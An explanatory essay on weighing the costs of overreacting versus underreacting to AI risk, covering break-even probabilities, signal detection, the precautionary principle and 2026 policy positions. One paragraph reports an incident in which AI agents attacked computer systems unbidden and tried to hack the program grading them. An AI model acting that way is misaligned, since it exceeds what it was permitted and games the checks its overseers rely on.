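# The costs of overreacting and underreacting to AI risk

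## What does it mean to overreact or underreact to AI risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as writing programs, screening job applicants or finding the weak points of a computer network. Governments and the companies that build AI can restrict it by requiring tests, delaying a release or forbidding a system outright. Every restriction makes people wait for a useful product or go without it. But if AI is left unrestricted, some systems may do harm that a rule would have prevented.

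An *overreaction* to AI risk is a restriction that does more harm than it prevents, typically because the risk was small or absent. An *underreaction* is a missing, late or weak restriction where a stronger one would have prevented more harm than it caused. Statisticians call these a false positive (or type I error) and a false negative (or type II error). A smoke alarm gives a false positive when it goes off over burnt toast and a false negative when it stays silent in a fire. Making the alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms, but it also means the alarm will miss more fires. Only a better sensor reduces both errors at once. Regulators face the same tradeoff when they have to decide using only the evidence they already have.

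### The risks and the restrictions

*Loss of control* means that AI systems pursue aims their operators did not intend and nobody can readily stop them. *Misuse* means that a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gives cyberattacks and bioterrorism as examples. *Everyday harms* arise when a system in ordinary use treats people badly, as when software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan discriminates against a protected group. *Regulating the Risks of AI*, by the legal scholar Kaminski, places this danger alongside crashes and unpredictability. Amodei also lists serious economic disruption. Loss of control is mainly a worry about *frontier models*, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, while even a fairly primitive program can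 discriminate.

The proposed restrictions range from light to heavy. A *reporting duty* only requires a developer to disclose its risk assessments or accidents. *Testing before release* means the developer, a government agency or a licensed outsider examines a model before customers get it. A *waiting period* bars a finished model from a certain use, such as helping to build its successor, for a set number of days. A *pause* temporarily stops development of the most capable systems, and a *ban* forbids a system or use indefinitely. The 2026 debate also includes proposals for *pacing*, or deliberately slowing gains in AI capability without halting development. A waiting period is one way to do this.

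Kaminski points out that choosing among these tools involves an assumption about whether the technology will be used. Regulators who require assessments and audits usually assume it will be and try to fix its flaws, while a ban leaves open the possibility that some systems should not be used at all.

### The four outcomes

In the simplest version of the problem, the risk is either serious or not, and the government either restricts AI or does not.

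| | The government restricts | The government does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| **The risk is serious** | *Warranted restriction*: the rule prevents more harm than it costs | *Underreaction*: people suffer harm that a rule would have prevented at lower cost |
| **The risk is not serious** | *Overreaction*: people lose benefits and gain little safety | *Warranted permission*: people get the benefits and little harm follows |

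A danger is "serious" here if the restriction under discussion would prevent more harm than it costs. Suppose that criminals would use some model to do $500 million of damage a year, and that two rules would each prevent nearly all of it. One is an identity check on customers, costing $20 million. The other is a ban on the model, costing $3 billion in lost products. The identity check is warranted, but the ban is an overreaction to the same danger. Whether a person is overreacting therefore depends on which restriction they have in mind, not only on whether AI is dangerous. Each restriction has its own *break-even probability*, the probability of harm above which it is worth its cost.

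If the damage were $5 billion instead, the ban would be better than doing nothing, but it would still waste almost $3 billion compared with the identity check, which would prevent the same harm. The table has no cell for this case because it compares one rule with no rule, and governments usually have several rules to choose from.

The table is also too simple because it treats the seriousness of the risk as fixed before anybody acts. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects this picture, which he compares to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, what safeguards they add, and whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. An AI developer has an obvious interest in this view, since it makes careful building look better than not building. Even so, the table is wrong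 to treat the risk as fixed. If a testing rule leads a company to repair a dangerous model, the released model will look as if it had never needed the rule.

### Bad decisions and bad luck

A homeowner has a house worth $300,000, with a 1 in 300 chance each year that it burns down, and insures it for $1,200 a year. After twenty years the homeowner has paid $24,000 and never made a claim. At those odds about 94 in 100 such homeowners will get through twenty years without a fire, so the lack of a claim doesn't show that the insurance was a mistake. Any of them whom the loss of a house would have ruined had good reason to buy it. A neighbour who went uninsured came out $24,000 ahead, but that luck doesn't make it a good decision to have accepted a roughly 1 in 15 chance of ruin.

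The same distinction applies to AI. A restriction that was reasonable on the evidence available can turn out to have been unnecessary, and a reckless permission can turn out to be harmless. A government has to choose a rule before it knows the outcome. For its purposes, an overreaction is a rule whose expected downsides outweigh the expected harm it prevents, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

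An accident that does little harm may be poor evidence that the precautions were adequate. Amodei's September essay gives an example, which he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that was grading them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the outcome alone gives little reason for new restrictions. Amodei instead considers what a more capable swarm with equally bad aims could have done. He worries that within six to twelve months one could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no probability for this, so the example doesn't show how large the risk was.

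If a government holds back a class of AI models and years pass without a disaster, the restriction may have prevented one, or none may have been coming. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the restriction was warranted or an overreaction.

Outcomes can show whether people misjudged a risk when there are many similar cases. One policy without a claim doesn't show whether insurance is overpriced, but if an insurer covers 10,000 houses, expects about 33 fires a year and keeps seeing two, it has overestimated the danger. The record of other regulated hazards is useful because officials made many decisions of the same general type, and historians can count how they turned out. Nobody has a comparable set of decisions about losing control of advanced AI.

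"The evidence then available" also depends partly on what officials chose to look for. An official who never asked for a test has a weak excuse for not knowing its result. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) call for a standardized and independently verified system to track AI's harms. Such a system would help most with harms common enough to count, such as discrimination in hiring. For a catastrophe that has not happened, it could at best record near misses.

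### Wrong target, wrong time

So far, this section has described reactions to AI risk as too strong, too weak or about right. A reaction can also be roughly the right strength but misdirected.

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, criticizes policymakers for treating "AI" as one object when it is a stack of layers, and asks which layer the risk comes from. In most of the scenarios that worry people, Stout argues, the risk comes less from a model's existence than from certain people's access to certain capabilities. A rule aimed at that access would require monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, or identity checks on customers who want the most sensitive functions, similar to the checks banks must run on their clients. Stout contrasts this with a plan for licensed private verifiers to assess whole AI systems and recertify them after every change, which would direct most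 of the effort at parts of the system that pose no special danger.

The identity check fits misuse well, though Stout does not say it is obviously correct even there. It would do little about loss of control, which can cause harm without a malicious customer. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that regulators should give as much attention to risks in the industries that apply AI as to the risks of frontier models. People who agree entirely about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about where rules should apply.

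A badly aimed rule can be too strict and too lax at once. For example, a law might require every organisation to file a long safety assessment before offering any AI product to the public. A dentist who wanted a program to schedule appointments would pay a consultant to write the assessment. A frontier developer could easily afford its own assessment, and in the months before filing it could use the new model inside the company, where the law would not apply and a loss of control could begin. Calling the law "moderate" on average would obscure both its overreaction to the dentist and its underreaction to the developer.

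Kaminski finds that risk regulation works best on quantifiable problems and tends to overlook other harms and the people who suffer them, who are often already marginalised. A regulator can count self-driving car crashes much more easily than job applicants whom a hiring program rejected for bad reasons, since most of those applicants never learn what happened.

The value of a pause also depends on its timing. Campaigners first proposed one in 2023, and Amodei thinks it made little sense then. The models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, so nobody would have known how to use the extra time. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, because current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei ran an AI company in 2023 that a pause would have hurt, so he is not a neutral judge of that year's proposal.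 Still, he is right to ask how the extra time would be used, and the same question applies to any delay, including his own.

The length of a delay is also a poor guide to its effect. Eli Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which models the course of AI development and favours a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that if a company postponed one pretraining run (the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of data) by six weeks while its other research continued, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later. If companies instead always waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. These are median results from the group's own model, which rests on contestable assumptions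 about how AI speeds up AI research. If they are even roughly right, a six-week delay can improve safety less than a two-week one.

### The dispute in late 2026

Amodei wants a federal law to slow progress at the frontier, but calls a halt or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time for a deal with China. President Donald Trump told CBS in November "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they do not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Later that month he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, and that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as quoted in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*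 (2026) and in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which cites the White House press pool. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust", a narrower objection that would leave room for strong domestic rules. Critics in think tanks and policy journals worry about losing AI's benefits. Stout warns that broad oversight would slow the spread of AI that defends against attacks, and Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, attributes calls for a permanent ban on "superintelligence" to an aversion to the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, also published by the American Enterprise Institute, where Pethokoukis writes, ties any American slowdown to matching Chinese restraint. Others accept that companies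 are racing too fast but object to who would control the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself. Federal legislation has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that this could change once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

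## How likely must a harm be before restricting AI is worth its cost?

A government doesn't need to be sure that an AI system is dangerous before restricting it. How sure it needs to be depends on how much harm would come from restricting a safe system, compared with leaving a dangerous one unrestricted.

### The break-even formula

Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous. Let C_over be the cost of restricting the system if it is harmless. Let C_under be the cost of permitting it if it is dangerous, compared with restricting it.

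A government that restricts the system makes a mistake only if the system is harmless, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p) × C_over. If the government permits the system, the expected cost of its mistake is p × C_under. Restricting is the better bet when

p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If both mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. If wrongly permitting a system is nine times as bad as wrongly restricting one, it is 10%, and the government should restrict some systems that are probably harmless.

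Doctors have had the same rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before treatment makes sense. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues restate it in *The threshold model revisited* (2018). In their version, C_over is the harm of treating a healthy patient and C_under is the benefit of treating a sick one. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Malaria kills quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be nearly certain of the cancer before giving it.

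### Rules that only partly work

Most restrictions cost something even when the danger is real, and few of them remove it completely. Let K be what a rule costs in every case, L the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts, and e the fraction of that loss the rule averts. A mistaken restriction wastes K. A mistaken permission loses eL but saves K, so it costs eL − K. Putting these into the formula gives K / (K + eL − K), and the rule pays when

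p > K / (eL)

The ban from the previous section costs $3 billion and would stop nearly all of $5 billion in criminal damage, so it is worth having only if the damage is more than 60% likely. The identity check costs $20 million and would stop the same damage, so it is worth having if the damage is more than 0.4% likely.

Now suppose that a rule to slow frontier models costs $50 billion, that the disaster it guards against would cost $5 trillion, and that the rule would avert a fifth of that loss. The threshold is 50 / (0.2 × 5,000), or 5%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the answer changes a great deal when they do:

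| Cost of the rule (K) | Loss (L) | Fraction averted (e) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $5 trillion | 0.2 | 5% |
| $50 billion | $50 trillion | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| $500 billion | $5 trillion | 0.2 | 50% |
| $50 billion | $5 trillion | 0.02 | 50% |
| $50 billion | $5 trillion | 0.005 | 200%, so never worth it |

Arguments about AI policy usually concentrate on the probability of disaster, p, but the share of the loss that a rule would avert, e, matters just as much. Suppose two officials agree that the chance of disaster is 10% and that a rule would cost 1% of the potential loss. If one thinks the rule would avert a fifth of the loss, the threshold is 5% and that official should support it, but if the other thinks it would avert only a twentieth, the threshold is 20% and that official should oppose it. A rule that slows careful developers while careless ones catch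 up could even make e negative, and then no probability of disaster would justify it.

It's also easy to mismatch p and L. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss. Suppose p is the probability that a model *could* help someone build a weapon. Then L must be the average loss from such a model, including cases where nobody uses it that way. If p is instead the probability of an actual attack, L is the damage from an attack. An analyst who combines the first p with the second L will exaggerate the danger.

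Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, applied this method to a real budget. They estimated that the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and they valued the losses from those attacks at $200 billion. If the extra spending halved the losses from terrorism, it would break even only if terrorists would otherwise have carried out three attacks of that size every four years, or 300 attacks a year like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Mueller and Stewart found these rates implausible and concluded that the increase was probably too large. The break-even rate is lower for more destructive attacks. For a nuclear explosion in New York that caused $5 trillion in losses, and spending that cut the risk by a quarter, it is about one attack every 17 years.

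This approach is attractive because nobody has to estimate the probability of an attack in advance. Readers only have to decide whether the required number is believable. Mueller and Stewart could compare their answer with the 54 known cases of Islamist plots or attacks within the United States in twelve years, which killed 19 people, but there is no such record for loss of control of AI.

The threshold may also change with time. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that the costs of acting early, for example by adding guardrails after a worrying test, often add up without compounding. In a pandemic, by contrast, each infection causes more infections, so a short delay can multiply the damage. If harm from AI spread in the same way, the harm L would grow faster than the cost K, and the threshold for early action would be lower. This seems right for guardrails, but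 the costs of a long pause could compound too, if each year's AI would have sped up the next year's medical research.

### What evidence adds

So far p has been a fixed number, but a regulator can test a system before deciding whether to restrict it. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) models this choice with signal detection theory, a method for deciding when noisy readings justify raising an alarm.

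Suppose a test gives every AI system a danger score. Harmless systems score 0 on average, and dangerous ones average higher. Each group's scores follow a bell curve, so some harmless systems will score higher than some dangerous ones. The statistic d′ ("d-prime") measures how well the test tells the groups apart. It is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The two curves coincide at d′ = 0, which makes the test useless, and barely overlap at d′ = 3.

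The regulator picks a cutoff and restricts every system that scores above it. A lower cutoff catches more of the dangerous systems and also more of the harmless ones. The best cutoff depends on the base rate, meaning the share of systems that are dangerous, which plays the part of p. It also depends on the costs of the two mistakes. The *error-cost ratio* combines all of these:

R = (1 − p) × C_over / (p × C_under)

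This is the expected cost of a mistaken restriction divided by the expected cost of a mistaken permission, before anyone has seen the test result. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, Kaivanto's formula for the best cutoff becomes

cutoff = d′/2 + ln(R)/d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. When R is 1 the logarithm is zero, and the cutoff sits halfway between the two averages. When R is below 1, mistaken permissions are the bigger worry, the logarithm is negative and the cutoff moves down. A score right at the cutoff is R times as likely to come from a dangerous system as from a harmless one. This is the same as using the score to update p and then checking whether the new p is above the break-even probability.

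For example, suppose one system in ten is dangerous, and permitting a dangerous system does nine times as much harm as restricting a harmless one. Then R = (0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 9) = 1. With a weak test (d′ = 1), the regulator restricts about 31% of the harmless systems and misses about 31% of the dangerous ones. With a strong test (d′ = 3), both figures fall to about 7%.

Better evidence doesn't always reduce both kinds of error, though. Suppose a mistaken permission costs 90 times as much as a mistaken restriction, so that R = 0.1. With the weak test, the best policy restricts 96% of harmless systems and misses about 0.25% of dangerous ones. With the strong test, it restricts 23% and misses about 1.2%. The total expected cost of mistakes falls by about two thirds, entirely because the regulator restricts fewer harmless systems. So people who worry mainly about catastrophe should expect better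 tests to justify fewer restrictions, and companies that want fewer restrictions have a reason to pay for better tests.

If the costs are lopsided enough, hardly any test result could change the decision. This gives Kaivanto three zones. When R is very small, the regulator should restrict without waiting for more evidence, and when R is very large, it should permit without waiting. In between, it should wait and monitor. The borders depend on how small a chance of a surprising result the regulator is willing to ignore. With that chance at 1%, the formula gives these values:

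| Power of the test (d′) | Each error rate when R = 1 | Restrict at once if the expected cost of a mistaken permission is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% | 1.6 times that of a mistaken restriction |
| 1 | 31% | 17 times |
| 2 | 16% | about 775 times |
| 3 | 7% | about 97,000 times |

The threshold for permitting at once is found the same way as the threshold for restricting at once, but with the two mistakes, overreacting and underreacting, swapped. The better the test, the wider the range of cases in which it's worth waiting for the result.

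When the evidence is useless (d′ = 0), the middle zone disappears. The regulator should permit if R is above 1 and restrict if R is below 1, which happens exactly when p > C_over / (C_over + C_under), so the model reduces to the break-even formula. Kaivanto uses this result to explain polarisation. People who don't trust the scientists act as if d′ were zero, so even a small disagreement about costs leads one group to demand a shutdown and another to demand no restrictions.

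*Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes three zones for doctors as well: doing nothing, investigating further and treating immediately. A patient may get worse while the doctor waits for more tests. Kaivanto's basic model covers a single date, so it leaves out what happens during the wait. An AI system may do damage if it stays in use while the regulator monitors it, and nobody benefits from it if it stays on hold. A limited, supervised trial can reduce both losses.

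The method has a more serious problem with the most capable AI systems. A regulator can list the ways a loan-screening program might fail and roughly estimate the costs, but nobody can list everything people might do with a general-purpose system. Kaivanto concludes in a September 2025 revision that the error costs of general-purpose systems cannot be credibly identified. The base rate of dangerous systems is also hard to estimate, because there is no large set of past frontier models that researchers have classified as dangerous or harmless. The method therefore works best for everyday harms and worst for loss of control, the subject of the fiercest dispute in 2026. Kaivanto offers it as a structure for reasoning and doesn't expect regulators to apply the formula mechanically.

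### When nobody knows the probability

Some people think p can't be given a sensible number. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses cases where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. This is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls it a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies use to evaluate rules, and gives climate tipping points as an example.

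Break-even analysis can work even when estimates are very uncertain, as long as the uncertainty has limits. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The rule is worth having because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Similarly, if experts could say only that the chance of an AI disaster was between 10% and 30%, a rule that breaks even at 5% would be worth having. If their range were 1% to 20%, the analysis wouldn't settle the matter, because the true chance could be above or below the threshold. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) finds the same difficulty in the debate about when to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer.

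Sunstein's hardest case is a technology whose costs and benefits both range from zero to $900 billion or far more, with no probabilities for anything in between. One response is *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein points out that avoiding the worst case can be very expensive, forfeit enormous benefits, and create new risks that are just as uncertain. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made most sense for people who care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, but a patient waiting for a cure that AI might help find would care a lot about such gains.

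In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that policymakers cannot do without probabilities. Someone invited to a restaurant during a Covid outbreak must go or stay home, and either choice implies a view of the risk. Similarly, a government that accepts the other figures but rejects the illustrative $50 billion rule as too costly is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 5%.

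Sunstein quotes a good example on the other side from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist could be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody should act on the number because it would mean little. Phillips-Robins is right that officials who refuse to estimate a probability still have to decide, but the probability implied by their decision may reflect habit or lobbying more than evidence. Requiring them to state and defend that number would still help.

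### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The threshold, K/(eL), falls as the loss L grows, so a large enough loss makes it arbitrarily small. Governments often price lives using the *value of a statistical life*, the amount they will spend to prevent one expected death. Mueller and Stewart give a common figure of $6 million to $7 million. At $6.25 million each, eight billion lives come to $50 quadrillion. A $50 billion rule that cut the expected loss from extinction by a fifth would break even if the probability of extinction were 1 in 200,000. Counting future generations would lower the threshold further.

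Philosophers call the resulting problem *Pascal's mugging*. In a 2009 paper of that name, Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who promises to return the next day with a huge reward if Pascal hands over his wallet. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can name a reward so large that the expected gain is positive. Anyone who follows expected values without limit can be robbed this way, and the same reasoning could lead a government to accept any restriction if the claimed harm were large enough.

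This is a good objection to arguments that rely on tiny probabilities. Nobody can tell a 1 in 200,000 chance of extinction from a 1 in 20 million chance, yet the expected benefit of restricting AI equals the cost in the first case and is only a hundredth of it in the second. Unrestricted AI might also have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, and it would be arbitrary to count remote dangers but not remote benefits. But the objection doesn't work against somebody who has reasons to put the risk at 5% or 10%. People buy insurance against much less likely events, and this is generally considered reasonable.

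One possible fix is to ignore every risk below some fixed probability. Kaivanto considers this a mistake, because whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on the costs and on the quality of the evidence. Phillips-Robins also opposes arbitrary cutoffs, but thinks that when a tiny chance of a vast loss determines the result, agencies should have to justify the policy in words as well as numbers. A written justification wouldn't settle close cases, but it would expose a calculation that depends entirely on one speculative number.

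The economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), based on *fat tails*, distributions in which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they get worse. If a $1 trillion loss has a probability of 1%, a $10 trillion loss 0.2%, and a $100 trillion loss 0.04%, they add $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion to the expected loss. Each loss is less likely than the one before but adds twice as much, so the total depends mostly on the largest loss the analyst includes.

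Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people have little data about extremes, because they're also unsure how widely the outcomes are spread. If the value people place on a little more consumption also rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is infinite. Weitzman concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend on an almost arbitrary assumption about the worst cases, not that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that the expected loss is infinite only under special conditions, including the one about consumption. Capping the loss makes the expected loss finite, but somebody still has to choose the cap. Anyone estimating the cost of losing control of AI has to make the same choice with even less data.

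### Values that people refuse to trade

All of these formulas assume that people will accept some amount of one thing in exchange for another. But Kaivanto discusses *protected values*, which some people will not give up even slightly for any compensation. For instance, someone who thinks all species are sacred won't accept any sum of money for the extinction of one.

In the formula, a protected value works like an infinite loss. For someone who thinks a mistaken permission is infinitely bad, the break-even probability is zero, so the slightest risk justifies a ban. Someone else may think a mistaken restriction is infinitely bad, perhaps because they see controls on software as an intolerable violation of free speech, and they would reject a restriction unless the harm were certain. More evidence won't settle their disagreement, since neither one's answer depends on p. The strictest versions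 of the precautionary principle come close to the first position.

Treating human extinction as infinitely bad also doesn't settle whether to restrict AI. Permitting advanced AI carries some chance of extinction, but so does restricting it, if AI might have helped to stop an engineered virus. Both options then have infinite expected harm, so comparing their expected harms can't show which is better. To choose between them, a person who holds this view has to estimate which option makes extinction less likely.

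A strong preference doesn't have to be absolute. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients weigh harm from a treatment more heavily than harm from the disease. A voter could likewise treat a dollar lost to a government restriction as twice as bad as a dollar lost to an accident. In the illustrative case, that would raise the threshold from 5% to 10%.

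## Does the precautionary principle tell us which mistake to avoid?

The break-even formula needs a probability and an estimate of each loss, and officials facing a new technology often have neither. The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules for such cases. They share the idea that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. West Germany based its environmental policy on an early form of the principle in the mid-1970s. By the early 2000s, at least fourteen international documents contained some version of it (Sunstein, 2003, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*). Much of its appeal comes from cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm and acted too late.

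### The weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. They agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

The best-known strong version of the precautionary principle is a statement from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the text.

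| | Rio Declaration (1992) | Wingspread Statement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat that triggers it** | Serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| **Duty** | Don't use uncertainty as a reason for delay | Take precautionary measures |
| **Cost** | Measures must be cost-effective | No condition |
| **Burden of proof** | No rule | On whoever proposes the activity |

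"Cost-effective" is a weaker condition than it may sound. A measure is cost-effective if nothing cheaper would give the same protection, even if the protection isn't worth the price. The earlier example was a $3 billion ban on a model that criminals would use to do $500 million of damage. The ban isn't cost-effective if a $20 million identity check would work as well. If no such check existed, the ban could be cost-effective despite costing six times what it saved.

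The strong version of the precautionary principle would require a developer to show that a product was safe up to some threshold, and people can argue about how high that should be. Critics often assume that the developer would need absolute certainty, which nobody can have, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* treats this as a misconception. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. An untested model goes on sale if a regulator has to prove it dangerous, but stays in the laboratory if the developer has to prove it safe. The burden also affects how much testing anyone does, because a company that can sell its product until somebody proves harm has a reason not to look for any. This is a good argument for putting at least some of the burden on AI developers, who have the models, the training records and the staff to study them.

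Sunstein considers the weak version a truism, though a useful one. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its dangers were certain. He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. But an official can accept all this and still not know whether a particular restriction would be an overreaction.

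### Dangers on both sides

Sunstein objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he reads as requiring officials to regulate any activity that might harm people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this version forbids every option, because regulation creates risks too. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Blocking genetically modified rice may protect ecosystems but deprive poor people of cheap, nutritious food. Ground-level ozone damages health, but some evidence suggests it also reduces skin cancer and cataracts, so the principle seems to require both strict limits and no limits.

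He also discusses a proposal to lower the American limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Each year it would have cost over $200 million and saved anywhere from five lives to more than a hundred. That is between $2 million and $40 million per life, a range that includes the usual value of a statistical life ($6 million to $7 million). The head of the Environmental Protection Agency described places where the cost of removing arsenic had closed the water company, and residents had dug wells with even worse water. Telling an official to be cautious doesn't help them choose between the two limits.

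Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people usually notice one risk and overlook the others. The Wingspread participants partly anticipated this problem, since they wanted officials to examine every alternative, including doing nothing. An official who followed their statement would have to think about coal before banning nuclear power. But they gave no rule for choosing when every alternative is dangerous.

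The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* that avoiding risk can make people less safe. Most improvements in medicine and product design come from trial and error, so a regulator who forbids trials until every error has been ruled out also prevents discoveries that would have made later products safer. According to a summary of his work on the website Contemporary Thinkers, a ban on a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may also lead manufacturers to replace it with one that scientists know much less about. Wildavsky thought that societies should usually aim for *resilience*, the ability to learn and recover from errors.

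Wildavsky's argument for trial and error is persuasive when errors are small, visible and easy to correct. If a scheduling program double-books patients, the clinic complains and the developer fixes it. Trial and error works less well for a hiring program that rejects people unfairly, because nobody learns from the error unless somebody audits the program. A loss of control over an AI system might leave nobody able to correct the error. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, so his argument supports small, supervised trials of frontier models better than it supports releasing them without restrictions.

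Applying the principle only to catastrophes isn't enough to avoid Sunstein's objection, as the philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002. Suppose the rule is to prevent any activity that might lead to catastrophe. A supporter of banning frontier AI can say that it might escape human control and kill everyone. An opponent can say that a ban might drive the work into secret military laboratories, from which a worse system would escape. Because the rule applies whenever a catastrophe is possible, it forbids both the AI and the ban.

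The usual answer is that the threat has to be realistic. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate policy, finds that all scholars working on the subject seem to agree. The philosopher David Resnik requires scientific arguments for a threat, for instance that it fits what is already known or resembles something that has happened before. This requirement excludes far-fetched scenarios, but not secret military laboratories. When both catastrophes are realistic, somebody has to judge which is more likely, but the principle was supposed to help in cases where nobody can make that judgment.

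### Narrower versions

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, proposed a version in 2006 that applies only in special circumstances. It uses the worst-case rule, maximin. In an example that Sunstein quotes, option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Nobody knows the odds. Gardiner would choose B, and he thinks maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

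- Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
- The people deciding care little about gains beyond the minimum that caution guarantees.
- The riskier option could have an unacceptable outcome.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Without the condition about gains, maximin leads to bad decisions. Sunstein imagines a technology that would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Maximin would require banning it. He thinks adding the condition risks making the principle trivial, since of course people should avoid a possible catastrophe if they would give up almost nothing to do so. That is mostly right, but people sometimes refuse precautions even when they would give up little by taking them, and Gardiner's conditions make clear what they would have to show to justify refusing. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) raises a different objection,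 that a handful of separate practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single rule does.

Other scholars prefer *minimax regret*. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been, and the rule is to make the largest possible regret as small as possible. Sven Ove Hansson's example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through, is a lake that seems to be dying. Officials can add iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water (−5), or do nothing and perhaps lose the lake (−12). Scientists disagree about what would happen:

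| | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers by itself | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Add the chemical** | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing and minimax regret favours adding the chemical. Each rule has defenders who consider it the right reading of the precautionary principle.

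Maximin and minimax regret can also disagree about AI. When the cost of a restriction is known, maximin gives the same answer as assuming that the danger is certain, so it favours any restriction with a break-even probability below 100%. Minimax regret compares the costs of the two mistakes, which gives the same answer as assuming that the danger is as likely as not, so it favours a restriction only if the break-even probability is below 50%. The $3 billion ban that would stop $5 billion in damage breaks even at 60%, so only maximin favours it. Neither rule requires a probability estimate, but choosing between them has the same effect as choosing a probability.

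The philosopher Daniel Steel responds more directly to the charge that the principle forbids everything. His version has three adjustable parts: the harm to be avoided, the evidence needed before acting, and the precaution. The precaution must be proportionate, which means both consistent and efficient. It is *consistent* if the same version of the principle does not also recommend against it, and *efficient* if it is the least costly precaution that passes this test. An official starts with a safety target and then uses the lowest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

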